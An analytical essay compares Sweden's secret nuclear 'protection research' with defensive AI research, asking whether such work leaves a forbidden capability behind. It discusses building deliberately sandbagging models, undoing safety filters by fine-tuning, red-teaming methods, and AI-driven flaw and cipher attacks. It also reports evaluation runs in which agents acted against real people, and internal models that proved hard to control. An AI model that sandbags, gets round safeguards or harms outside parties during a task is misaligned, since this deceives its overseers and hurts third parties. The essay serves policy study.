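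In December 1958, five months after parliament confined FOA to protection research, State Department analysts reported that the Swedish government seemed convinced it needed nuclear weapons. The Swedes hoped to start production in 1963 or 1964, and the Supreme Commander thought 30 bombs possible by 1968. The analysts doubted that Sweden would have enough plutonium before 1965, basing their estimate on the civilian programme, which Sweden had recently cut back. Obtaining plutonium did turn out to be the slowest part of the work.

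Their next report, of 12 February 1960, was titled "Swedish Government initiates nuclear weapons research". Two months earlier the Social Democratic committee had recommended broader protection research. The timing suggests that the title refers to that recommendation. If so, the analysts recognized at once that "protection research" meant weapons research.

They were much worse at judging whether Sweden would go ahead. In the same report, they judged the Swedish opposition too weak to stop or even delay the plans, and they expected the government to keep trying to buy weapons abroad. By the next year Erlander had privately turned against a Swedish bomb. According to Arms Control Wonk, American intelligence still thought in 1964 that Sweden was on its way to a bomb. The laboratories and reactors looked much the same after Erlander changed his mind, so evidence about them could not reveal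 that he had.

#### The policy of April 1960

Jonter shows that the United States hesitated before deciding to oppose a Swedish bomb. In May 1959 the State Department considered supplying Sweden with weapons under joint control, because a refusal might drive the Swedes to build their own, over which the United States would have no control. But American law allowed such arrangements only with countries that contributed to mutual defence, and joint control would have been a sharp break with Swedish neutrality.

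On 6 April 1960 the National Security Council, which advises the president, decided that the United States would sell Sweden modern conventional arms but supply no warheads, and would "discourage Sweden from producing its own nuclear weapons". Its main reason was that Sweden would do more for the defence of the West by spending the money on modernising its conventional forces than on building a bomb. The council knew that a Swedish bomb might help it persuade Norway and Denmark to accept nuclear weapons on their soil, but did not find this reason strong enough.

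The council also judged that Sweden could not build a bomb without foreign help with the design and without permission to buy Western equipment. It was probably too pessimistic about the design, since two years later the Supreme Commander's nuclear device group thought it understood the problem fairly well. The council's judgement that Sweden depended on foreign supplies was sounder.

When Seaborg, whose commission sent inspectors to Sweden, questioned Rydberg in January 1963, the United States had known about Swedish interest in nuclear weapons for eight years. Rydberg told him that Sweden had no weapons programme, but that its protection research would help one. Both statements were true because the government had arranged things that way. Seaborg replied that he understood, which suggests that little of this was new to him.

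None of this reached the Swedish public at the time. Jonter collected most of the American documents at the National Archives in Washington in 1996.

#### The inspections

The American inspectors had the narrower task of checking that Sweden used American material only for peaceful purposes. They could examine the design of any reactor that used such material before it started, study operating data and go through the accounts of nuclear material. They made their first visit in May 1960, to R2, a research reactor at Studsvik.

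Jonter found in FOA's records that Magnusson had described the planned R2 reactor to the military command in April 1954 as the prototype for research on producing plutonium. R2's inspectors may not have known this. After the Geneva conference of 1955, AB Atomenergi built the reactor largely to American designs, to run on American enriched uranium, and the Atomic Energy Commission offered 350,000 dollars towards the cost. With American help, a reactor planned as a step towards plutonium became a materials-testing reactor that the United States could inspect.

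One or two officials came once or twice a year until 1972. At first they went through AB Atomenergi's quarterly reports with the company and checked the fuel elements at R2. The company largely designed the reporting routines itself, and the visits were friendly. Jonter found only one notable dispute. If the company mixed equal amounts of Swedish and American uranium, the Americans claimed the right to inspect the whole batch, while the Swedes accepted inspection of only half. Sweden avoided the problem by mixing as little as possible, which also kept Swedish uranium free of American control. A wish to avoid paperwork would also explain this practice.

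From 1964 the American inspectors also made a physical count of plutonium. Between 1964 and 1966 this took them to FOA's premises at Ursvik, the site of its plutonium laboratory, where FOA had been making plutonium metal. They could establish how many grams FOA held there, but the same plutonium could have been used for research on an enemy's weapon or on a Swedish one. Some of FOA's plutonium also came from Britain, and the United States had no right to inspect that.

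The largest gap was the 26 tonnes of American heavy water that Sweden had bought in May 1957, before the two countries agreed on a fuller system of inspection. When Sweden asked a month later for another 24 tonnes on the same terms, the commission insisted on a new agreement with inspection. In an October 1957 letter, the state power company Vattenfall called inspection troublesome and advised limiting its scope by concentrating American material in a few plants. The letter is weak evidence of a military motive because Vattenfall was planning power stations, not bombs, but the advice would have suited the military equally well.

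### The disclosure of 1985

By the 1980s Sweden was known for its work on disarmament, and its governments had rejected claims that anyone had worked towards a Swedish bomb in the 1960s. On 25 April 1985 *Ny Teknik* gave Larsson nearly thirty pages, under the headline "Build a Bomb!". The magazine thanked FOA and the Defence Staff for their courtesy over the secret documents, but regretted that the prime minister, Olof Palme, who had been a close aide to Erlander, had not been as open.

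The government answered the next day. According to the Los Angeles Times, the defence minister, Anders Thunborg, called reports that Sweden possessed nuclear weapons "utterly false" and said the government and parliament had taken a firm stand against producing them. Both statements were true, but they did not address *Ny Teknik*'s charge that the military had secretly done research in defiance of parliament. The same day, FOA confirmed the ten plutonium explosions and described them as protection research. Thunborg appointed Forssberg, the ministry's senior legal expert, to investigate what the press was calling "the atomic scandal".

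Once FOA confirmed the explosions, the dispute shifted immediately from whether they had happened to what they were for. The term "protection research" still worked as a defence on that question.

Some of the coverage went well beyond the facts. In *Small Swedish Earthquake*, a column for the *Spectator*, Brown (1985) mocked a report in *The Times* that Sweden had tested an atomic bomb in a suburb of Stockholm. The story was awkward for Palme's government, which faced an election that autumn. Brown thought Swedes were shocked because their leaders had first concluded that the bomb had no practical use, which left them free to regard it as wholly immoral. The discovery that research had continued into the 1970s then looked like hypocrisy.

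Brown was writing to amuse British readers, but the Swedish political scientist Stefan Lindström later offered a similar explanation. In a March 2000 newspaper article cited by Jonter, Lindström accused Swedish researchers of "archive-blindness". He said they were attached to the picture of a neutral country that promoted disarmament, and that it had become tactless to recall that leading Social Democrats had once favoured a bomb. Jonter adds that FOA's archive had never been completely closed and that many documents were declassified in the 1980s and 1990s. Secrecy therefore explains only part of the surprise, since anyone could have reread the debates of the 1950s and Garris's dissertation had used only open sources.

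### From the inquiry to the declaration

Forssberg, a ministry lawyer investigating the ministry's own agency, reported in April 1987, but the papers behind the report stayed secret until 4 May 1995. For eight years the public had to choose between Forssberg's account and a journalist's, and could check neither. Forssberg's independence was open to question, but someone who only wanted to defend the ministry would hardly have admitted that the research had a motive besides protection.

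The release of the papers in 1995 allowed historians to test both accounts. In the autumn of 1998 Jonter and Fröman, the former FOA physicist, began getting more documents declassified. By then the Swedish state had its own reason to want the story told. In 1998 Sweden signed the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, which gives the agency's inspectors more information and wider access. The agency had drawn it up after it became clear in 1991 that Iraq had been preparing to make nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty and regular inspections.

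Jonter (2003) explains in *Making a Historical Survey of a State's Nuclear Ambitions* that the protocol requires a state to declare its current nuclear activities and approved plans, but not its past activities. The Swedish nuclear inspectorate went further and attached Jonter's history to Sweden's declaration. The agency had taken on the project in 2000 as part of its own support programme. It had a practical interest in the result, because a history that accounts for old laboratories and traces of plutonium makes it easier for inspectors who find them to decide whether a state is hiding something now.

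Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania began similar surveys with Swedish help, and Finland started one independently. These surveys are useful, but they are voluntary, and the state that commissions one usually wants a particular result. Even Jonter's survey left out the ten explosions.

### What settled the question of purpose

The best evidence came from the letters in which FOA ordered studies. Jonter describes one from April 1963, in which FOA asked AB Atomenergi for a new comparison of reactors. FOA set a limit on plutonium-240, which weapon designers do not want. It asked for 80 or 160 kilograms of plutonium a year, made with Swedish uranium and Swedish heavy water. At the 6 kilograms per weapon that FOA had assumed in 1955, that would be enough for about 13 or 26 bombs a year. The letter is hard to explain unless somebody wanted to know how Sweden could arm itself.

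The cost studies support the same conclusion, but less strongly, because civilian planners also needed to know what reactors and reprocessing would cost. The government's directives are useful mainly for the dispute over the rules, since they record what FOA was supposed to do.

Interviews are the weakest guide to the research's purpose. Former researchers at Grindsjön told Arms Control Wonk that they had never been instructed to build a weapon. This is probably true, but it would also be true if their employers had been preparing to build one, because a scientist can calculate how a metal behaves under pressure without knowing why the question matters. For the study of AB Atomenergi, Jonter interviewed eight participants, including Rydberg. They read a draft before giving their own accounts. This let them correct mistakes and fill gaps where nobody had kept records, but it may also have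 biased their memories towards the draft.

The table sets out how much of this evidence an American inspector of the 1960s could have seen.

| Evidence | What it reveals about purpose | Could an American inspector see it? | When could outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts of nuclear material | Very little | Yes, for American material | In Jonter's studies of 2001 and 2002 |
| FOA's letters to AB Atomenergi | A wish for weapons-grade plutonium from Swedish sources | No | Some of them by 2002 |
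| AB Atomenergi's reactor studies | The cost and scale of a Swedish supply | No | Most were still secret in 2002 |
| The nuclear device group's report of 1962 | A plan for a hundred Swedish weapons | No | By 2002 |
| Memories of those involved | Varies with what each person knew | Only if they chose to talk, as Rydberg did | From 1985 |

Almost all the evidence of the research's purpose was in documents, but the inspectors had come to count nuclear material. Better inspectors would not have changed this, because the agreement gave them no right to see FOA's letters. American diplomats and intelligence analysts understood the purpose much better because their sources were conversations with the people in charge.

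Even the Additional Protocol might not have caught the Swedish studies. It covers approved plans for the nuclear fuel cycle, including research, so Sweden would have had to declare a reprocessing plant at Sannäs if it had approved one. A secret cost estimate for such a plant, made for a weapon that nobody had approved, may well not have counted as a plan.

### What remains classified

The papers open in 2001 were incomplete, but Jonter believed they were enough to judge FOA's research. Sweden kept some documents secret for reasons of national security and others because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since a country that has renounced the bomb should not publish instructions that would help another build one. This second reason is a good one, but the technical studies that could help a foreign weapons programme are also the best evidence of what Sweden intended.

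The reactor studies are the clearest case. AB Atomenergi produced eight of them for FOA, and at least five were still secret when Jonter published his study of the company in 2002. They include the plutonium studies of 1960, which are Jonter's main example of FOA breaking the rules. Jonter refers readers to Forssberg's inquiry for their general contents. Forssberg cleared FOA, so readers who want to check the original reports have to rely on his account on the point where he and Jonter disagree most.

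Many of the dealings between Stockholm and Washington were also still secret in 2009. Arms Control Wonk suggests that the two governments reached some kind of agreement when Sweden gave up its plans for nuclear weapons. The historian Wilhelm Agrell notes that in the late 1960s Sweden lengthened several air force runways to take strategic bombers, which its own air force did not have. A secret promise of American protection would explain the runways and might help explain why Swedish officers gave up the bomb so quietly, but few documents from the time are available to confirm it.

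## Which defensive AI research produces the capability it guards against

By the time FOA closed its plutonium laboratory, its protection research had given Sweden experienced scientists, secret reports and a little nuclear material, but no way to make plutonium in quantity. In defensive AI research, training a deceptive model to study deception leaves researchers with that model, while testing a chatbot for weaknesses may leave them with little more than a list of faults to repair.

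A law, a treaty or a company's own policy might forbid an organisation to have an AI system that can break into well-defended computers, but allow it to study how to defend against such systems. This defensive research could leave the organisation with four things that would help it obtain the forbidden system later. The most valuable are the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever holds them can run and modify the model without asking anyone. The others are data, such as records of successful attacks; tools, such as the software that sets a model to work on a task and scores the result; and staff who have learned what works. Data, tools and staff are of little use without a model to apply them to, whereas a strong model can make up for much missing expertise.

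### Five kinds of defensive work

The table starts with the work that leaves the most forbidden capability in the hands of the people who did it.

| Work | What it needs | What the team keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Building models with bad traits in order to study them | Weights, training data and compute | Weights with the trait, and the data and method that produced it |
| Using AI to find software and cryptographic flaws | A very capable model, through access or weights | Attacks that work until someone fixes the flaws, and the search software; also the weights, if the team works for the developer |
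| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Access with safety filters off, expert-written tasks, compute | Scored tasks, ways of drawing out a model's ability, trained testers |
| Red teaming through ordinary access | An account and skilled people | A list of weaknesses, which the developer can fix |
| Protecting weights from theft | Access to the systems that store the weights | Better security, and staff who understand how thieves work |

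#### Building models with bad traits

Researchers sometimes train a model to lie, cheat or hide its abilities so that they can study it. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a game to compare ten methods of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could. To test such a method, researchers have to make a model that they know is sandbagging.

The same thing happens when researchers test a safeguard by trying to undo it. In October 2026 AISI studied protein models with published weights, whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found the filtering effective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, a short round of further training. Testing durability means trying to restore the missing ability, and if that succeeds, the tester has a model with the ability the filter was meant to prevent.

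Building models with bad traits ranks first because it is the only one of the five kinds of research whose method is to make the forbidden thing. The team ends up with the weights and the knowledge of how to make them, and could repeat the process with a stronger model. The present danger is often small, because the bad traits are often tendencies, such as lying, and researchers often give them to models much weaker than the best ones. A small model that cheats on tests is not a threat. If the ranking considered only the danger of what the research leaves behind today, using the strongest models to find flaws would come first.

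#### Finding flaws with AI

Defenders have long searched their own software for flaws, and AI lets them search much faster. Whoever finds a flaw can repair it or use it to break in, so the search is defensive only if somebody repairs the flaw. After the repair, the flaw is of little use to an attacker, which is why this work comes second. The model can still find flaws as well as before, but the team keeps that capability only if it holds the model's weights.

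#### Dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how far a model could help cause serious harm, for example by hacking. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that these tests set a lower bound on a model's ability, since a model that completes a task certainly has the ability to do it. A model that fails may have been tested poorly. Evaluators therefore try to draw out a model's full ability by giving it better tools, more attempts and more compute, a process they call elicitation. According to AISI, raising the usual limits on compute changes how capable a model appears and how hard a task it can solve.

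A good evaluator thus becomes better than most users at getting dangerous capabilities out of a model. The tests can also be used for training. Developers already train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests, so a hacking test that a computer can score automatically could train a model to hack better. A June 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI used about fifteen sets of cybersecurity tests, and only one was explicitly about defence. One of the others contains 898 real software flaws to exploit and another 1,507.

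Evaluation still ranks below flaw-finding, because evaluators usually work on somebody else's model and have no finished attack on a real target. When the developer ends their access, they keep the tests and the skill, which they can use on any other model they can get.

#### Red teaming through ordinary access

Red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Those with ordinary access use the same service as customers and try to get past its safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, safeguards were improving, but the institute's testers had still found weaknesses in every system.

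Red teamers can reuse some of what they learn. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems. But the dangerous ability is in the developer's model, and the developer can fix the weakness or close the account. A red teamer who loses access still knows how to get past the safeguard but can no longer use the model it protected.

#### Protecting weights

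Security research comes last because it adds nothing to what a model can do and requires no dangerous skill beyond an understanding of theft. It does preserve a capability that the model's owner already has, and it may even make a forbidden model easier to keep, because the risk of theft is one of the best reasons to delete it. This may influence the owner's decision, but it doesn't create a new capability.

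This order depends on developers controlling access to their models. If the weights are public, even a red team keeps the model when the project ends, and the five differ less. But the team could then have downloaded the weights without doing any defensive research.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous. Instead it gave access to selected defenders. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, these include launch partners such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic committed up to 100 million dollars in usage credits and gave 4 million dollars to organisations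 that secure open-source software. It reported that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

The partners use the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, paying by the amount of text, and do not receive its weights. When the programme ends, they will have safer software and staff who have worked with a very capable model. Anthropic will still have the model, so Glasswing leaves most of the forbidden capability with the developer rather than the defenders.

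The programme did not create that capability. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and calls its strength in cybersecurity "a direct result" of its broader skill with software, since a model that can understand and change complex programs can also find their flaws. If so, a ban on hacking research alone would not have prevented the capability, because Anthropic got it by training a model to program well, much as the Swedish military hoped to get plutonium from civilian reactors.

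#### How large the jump was

A company has commercial reasons to call its model dangerously good, so outside evidence matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that Anthropic had claimed together, finding flaws in software and exploiting them (working out how to use a known flaw to break in).

The evidence on exploitation is strong. Epoch combined its fifteen or so tests into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The interval for Mythos Preview is wide, but even its lower end is a real jump. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both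 models scored near the maximum.

Epoch is less sure about finding flaws. By its count, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the organisations were spending far more on the search, partly with Anthropic's credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

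Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lay mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. This is partly because a model that can build a working attack can check that a suspected flaw is real, which saves human experts time. A version that could spot flaws but not exploit them would be safer to distribute but less useful to defenders, who benefit from the same skill that Anthropic wanted to keep from attackers.

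Restricting access has its own weak points. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, covered a report that outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Anthropic introduced it to selected partners. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect beyond the contractor's systems. The evidence is thin, and the outsiders would have gained use of the model but not its weights. The risk is still plausible because the programme includes more than fifty organisations, each with its own staff and suppliers.

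### The attack on HAWK

The second case shows more exactly what one defensive project costs and produces. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method of proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers, an international team that included Leo Ducas and researchers at Leiden and at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, wanted it to stay secure even against future quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). HAWK was not yet in use, but it was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

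Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview found an attack in about 60 hours, at a usage cost of roughly 100,000 dollars. One researcher supervised several copies of the model, which read the published work, ran calculations and exchanged messages. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical structures on which HAWK rests. The human help was mostly project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. One copy rejected the key idea as unworkable, and another found a way to use it.

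The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker if anyone could find it efficiently, but nobody had found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, designers had expected an attacker to need about 2<sup>64</sup> steps to recover a secret key. The new attack needs about 2<sup>38</sup>, or about 67 million times fewer. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical, but users would need keys twice as long to regain the expected security, which would remove many of HAWK's advantages over its rivals.

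Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack together with a notice to NIST's public mailing list.

Since nobody was using HAWK and anyone can now read about its weakness, the attack itself is almost worthless to a criminal. This is about the best ending a defensive project can have, because publication destroyed the value of the dangerous product. What remains is the ability to find such attacks, and the project left several pieces of that:

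- Anthropic still has the model and the software that coordinated its copies.
- The public has the paper on HAWK, code that demonstrates the attack, and a set of tests called CryptanalysisBench, which Anthropic built with academics in Zurich, Tel Aviv and Berlin to measure how well models break ciphers.
- Anthropic's staff know more cryptography than they did.

The last of these comes from a parallel project on AES, the most widely used cipher for data. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study weakened versions with fewer rounds to judge how strong the full cipher is. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, which does not threaten the full cipher. The model took about a week to come up with the idea. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become convinced it was right. They spent several hundred hours learning the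 cryptography needed to check it, so the project trained them in the same skill their employer was using the model for.

The HAWK result is the better established of the two, because Anthropic could run the whole attack and confirm that it recovered a key. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) also describes the two findings as very different in quality. As with software flaws, a working attack was the easiest way to prove that the defenders had found a real weakness.

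Anthropic's figure of 100,000 dollars covers the use of an existing model but not the cost of training it. Each further attempt is cheap for someone who has the model. The credits Anthropic set aside for Project Glasswing would pay for a thousand projects the size of the HAWK attack. In the same post, Anthropic reported practical attacks on weakened versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent, and smaller improvements in attacks on several more.

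Sweden's rules imply four tests, which concern aim, material, information and client. Only aim and client clearly separate this work from a hostile attack on HAWK, because a spy agency could have used the same model and ended up with the same code. Anthropic made the result useful to defenders by publishing it. The company acknowledges that this decision would be harder if a model broke a system that people already rely on. Publishing would then endanger users until somebody replaced the system, and staying silent would leave the company with a working secret attack. Anthropic wants academics, governments and industry to help decide what researchers should do in that case.

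### What government testers hold

The best-documented government tester is AISI, which the UK set up in November 2023. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models and, as AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes, had shared the results mainly with government and the companies. It now publishes much more. Its staff test whether models can hack or help with chemical and biological harm, and whether safeguards and monitoring systems hold. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* agrees with Epoch that the model improved on earlier ones, particularly at attacks that take many steps.

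Developers normally deploy their models with filters that block dangerous hacking requests, but AISI, as a trusted partner, can switch them off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation with 122 runs of seven models on two simulated computer networks. Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was used in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. AISI turned the filters off and gave the agents access to the open internet, a combination that is not available to the public.

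In a few of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its security. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations.

Nothing in these reports suggests that AISI holds the weights of the American companies' closed models. If Anthropic and OpenAI ended the arrangement, AISI would keep its simulated networks, software and testers, and could still use models with public weights. In 2026 it found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute with AISI's skills could therefore lose its privileged access and still have hacking ability about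 half a year behind the leading closed models, as long as developers keep publishing weights.

This makes the tester's contribution easier to see. Anyone with enough computers can use the public weights, but AISI also has people who know how to get the most out of them.

The American counterpart was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI was referring to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the same body under a new name. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The American centre also works with private companies, so companies as well as the state hold some of the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through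 CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of tests by the company Scale AI meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry.

It is harder to find out what the American government asks of developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had still not published it in September. Outsiders could know the tests existed, but not what access the government received or what it kept.

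Chinese researchers launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions. Its members need less help from foreign companies because several of the strongest models with public weights are Chinese. Anyone who evaluates such a model, in China or abroad, still has a copy afterwards.

### Models that stay inside the company

Testers and defenders mostly have temporary access to capabilities that the developer owns. What the developer does with a model it considers too dangerous to release therefore matters more than anything a tester keeps afterward.

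Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Two weeks later, the company announced that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would soon release the model broadly anyway. Only trusted testers would get the strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The evaluation changed who could use those abilities, but OpenAI itself kept all of them.

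Anthropic went further with a model it calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it but was using it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release them. This is a more ordinary reason for withholding a model than danger, and the improvement was smaller than the earlier jump to Mythos. Still, the example shows that a developer can use an unreleased model every day while the public knows about it only from a company report.

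By November the argument had spread to whole generations of models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use.

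The case for internal-only models is that far fewer people could misuse them. Criminals cannot send requests to a model that is not offered to the public, and a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers. The company could also pass on some of the benefits. Mills reports a proposal for companies to keep the strongest models to themselves and sell products built on them for science and business.

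One objection is that restricting a model to employees does not make its weights any less capable, and a thief who got hold of them would have the same capability. Another follows from the employees' own account. Sealed plutonium stays where its owner puts it, but a company keeps a model for internal use so that it can work, and a model that is hard to control in a test may also be hard to control when it is writing the company's software.

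Anthropic's spokesperson accepted much of this. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the spokesperson told Mills, and said the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. The company said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Both companies have a financial interest in continuing, and some of their employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety.

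Of these proposals, only stopping training, as some employees want, would keep a more dangerous model from existing. Delaying a release, limiting it to trusted testers or keeping a model internal all leave the developer with the full capability. Under an internal-only policy, a company's own staff would be best placed to judge what it has, and government testers would see as much of the model as the company chose to show them.

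## Could defensive AI research preserve a hidden option?

Outsiders know that Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models than they sell, but FOA's position was harder for outsiders to judge. FOA worked under a ban and mostly kept to it, yet its research still brought Sweden somewhat closer to a bomb. A laboratory that studies dangerous AI under a ban might likewise make that AI easier to build, whether or not anyone intended it.

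### Published comparisons

Nobody seems to have compared Sweden's protection research with AI programmes, or to have analysed an AI programme as a hedge in the nuclear sense. The best evidence for this is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The lessons it collects concern the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the failed American plan for international control of atomic energy, arms control treaties, nuclear safety rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency, but not Sweden or hedging. The review covers only works in English that make recommendations for AI, so it could have missed a Swedish essay.

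Several writers have described something close to a hidden option. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, presents an economic model of two countries that pause AI development and describes a "latent breakout capacity" that grows while both honor the agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the nuclear term "breakout time" for the time a group would need to build a forbidden AI system. According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), "compute mobilization latency" has no established measure comparable to the tracking of nuclear stockpiles.

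*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) discusses latent states that might use AI to build a nuclear bomb in secret. In its most extreme scenario, the chance of undetected proliferation over ten years reaches 76 per cent. This is a different problem from a state using an AI programme itself as the hedge.

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. Hatz answers that comparing two technologies can be useful because they differ, since we also learn from finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The Swedish case is useful mainly in this way. Plutonium and AI models differ most in how hard they are to make and copy, and that difficulty determined how much FOA's research was worth.

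Sweden's history is also a reason not to treat an option as a plan. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* quotes Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, who wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. About a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued them from the 1950s onwards, and most, like Sweden, stopped. An AI laboratory might likewise be able to break a ban without ever wanting to.

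### Five claims and two kinds of ban

Anyone who suspects defensive AI research of preserving a forbidden capability has to accept five claims:

1. Defence against a dangerous capability requires people to study it.
2. The study leaves them with whatever is scarce, meaning the thing that would otherwise hold them up.
3. What they keep holds its value.
4. Only a short step separates it from the forbidden capability.
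5. Outsiders cannot tell that the option exists, or what it is for.

All five conditions must hold for the same organisation at the same time. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the rest, the chance that all five held would be about 33 per cent. They are not independent, because a laboratory that holds a model's weights meets two of them at once: it has the scarce ingredient and only a short step left. The calculation only illustrates that five conditions can each be likely while the combination is unlikely.

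The answer also depends on what the ban forbids. A *training ban* stops developers from making more capable models. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, have drafted one that would prohibit training runs above a total of 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. No such ban exists, but the idea has moved closer to practical politics since they wrote. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (September 2026) assessed new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies on slowing development.

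A *use ban* forbids certain uses of a model, such as breaking into other people's computers, without banning the model itself. The European Union's AI Act is partly a use ban, since it prohibits marketing and using certain systems. According to *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025), the Act arguably leaves very little room even for research on those systems.

Lawmakers have a good reason to prefer use bans. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that strong coding ability is valuable for legitimate work and also helps attackers, so forbidding the ability would mean giving up substantial benefits. But a use ban leaves the ability in place and relies on the restraint of whoever runs the model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could reassure its rivals, separates guarantees about what AI systems can do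 from guarantees about what they will do. It concludes that even a developer acting in good faith would probably struggle to build a system that had a decisive capability but would refuse its operator's request to use it.

### Whether defenders need the dangerous capability

Defensive and offensive research overlap most in the technical details. Bergenäs gives the example of a nuclear detonator, which a defender benefits from understanding, and adds that this overlap makes it hard to date the end of Sweden's weapons work. The overlap is even stronger in computer security, because a defender has to know that a suspected flaw is real, and a working attack is the easiest proof.

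Yet the need to understand a threat doesn't determine how much understanding is enough. Arms Control Wonk describes the Swedish version of the argument as taking on "absurd proportions" once FOA's mandate widened to "expanded defensive research" in 1959. Plenty of defensive work needs no dangerous capability. People can install software fixes, restrict access and protect model weights without a model that can hack, just as FOA measured blast with conventional explosives. For a ban on offensive hacking, then, the claim that defence needs dangerous capability holds for finding flaws and testing models, but not for much other defensive work.

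For a training ban, the claim would have to be that safety researchers need models more capable than any that exist. Some do hope to use such models. Scher and colleagues describe plans at OpenAI and Anthropic to have advanced AI do much of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI's team for this no longer exists. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that stronger systems would be more likely to solve it but also more dangerous to create.

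If the companies are right that their safety research requires the training a ban would forbid, exempting that research would undo the ban. If they are wrong, researchers can study existing models. The evidence does not settle whether they are right. But their claim would justify continuing all the forbidden work, so it needs stronger support than hope, and this step of the argument is weak when applied to a training ban.

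### What the research leaves behind

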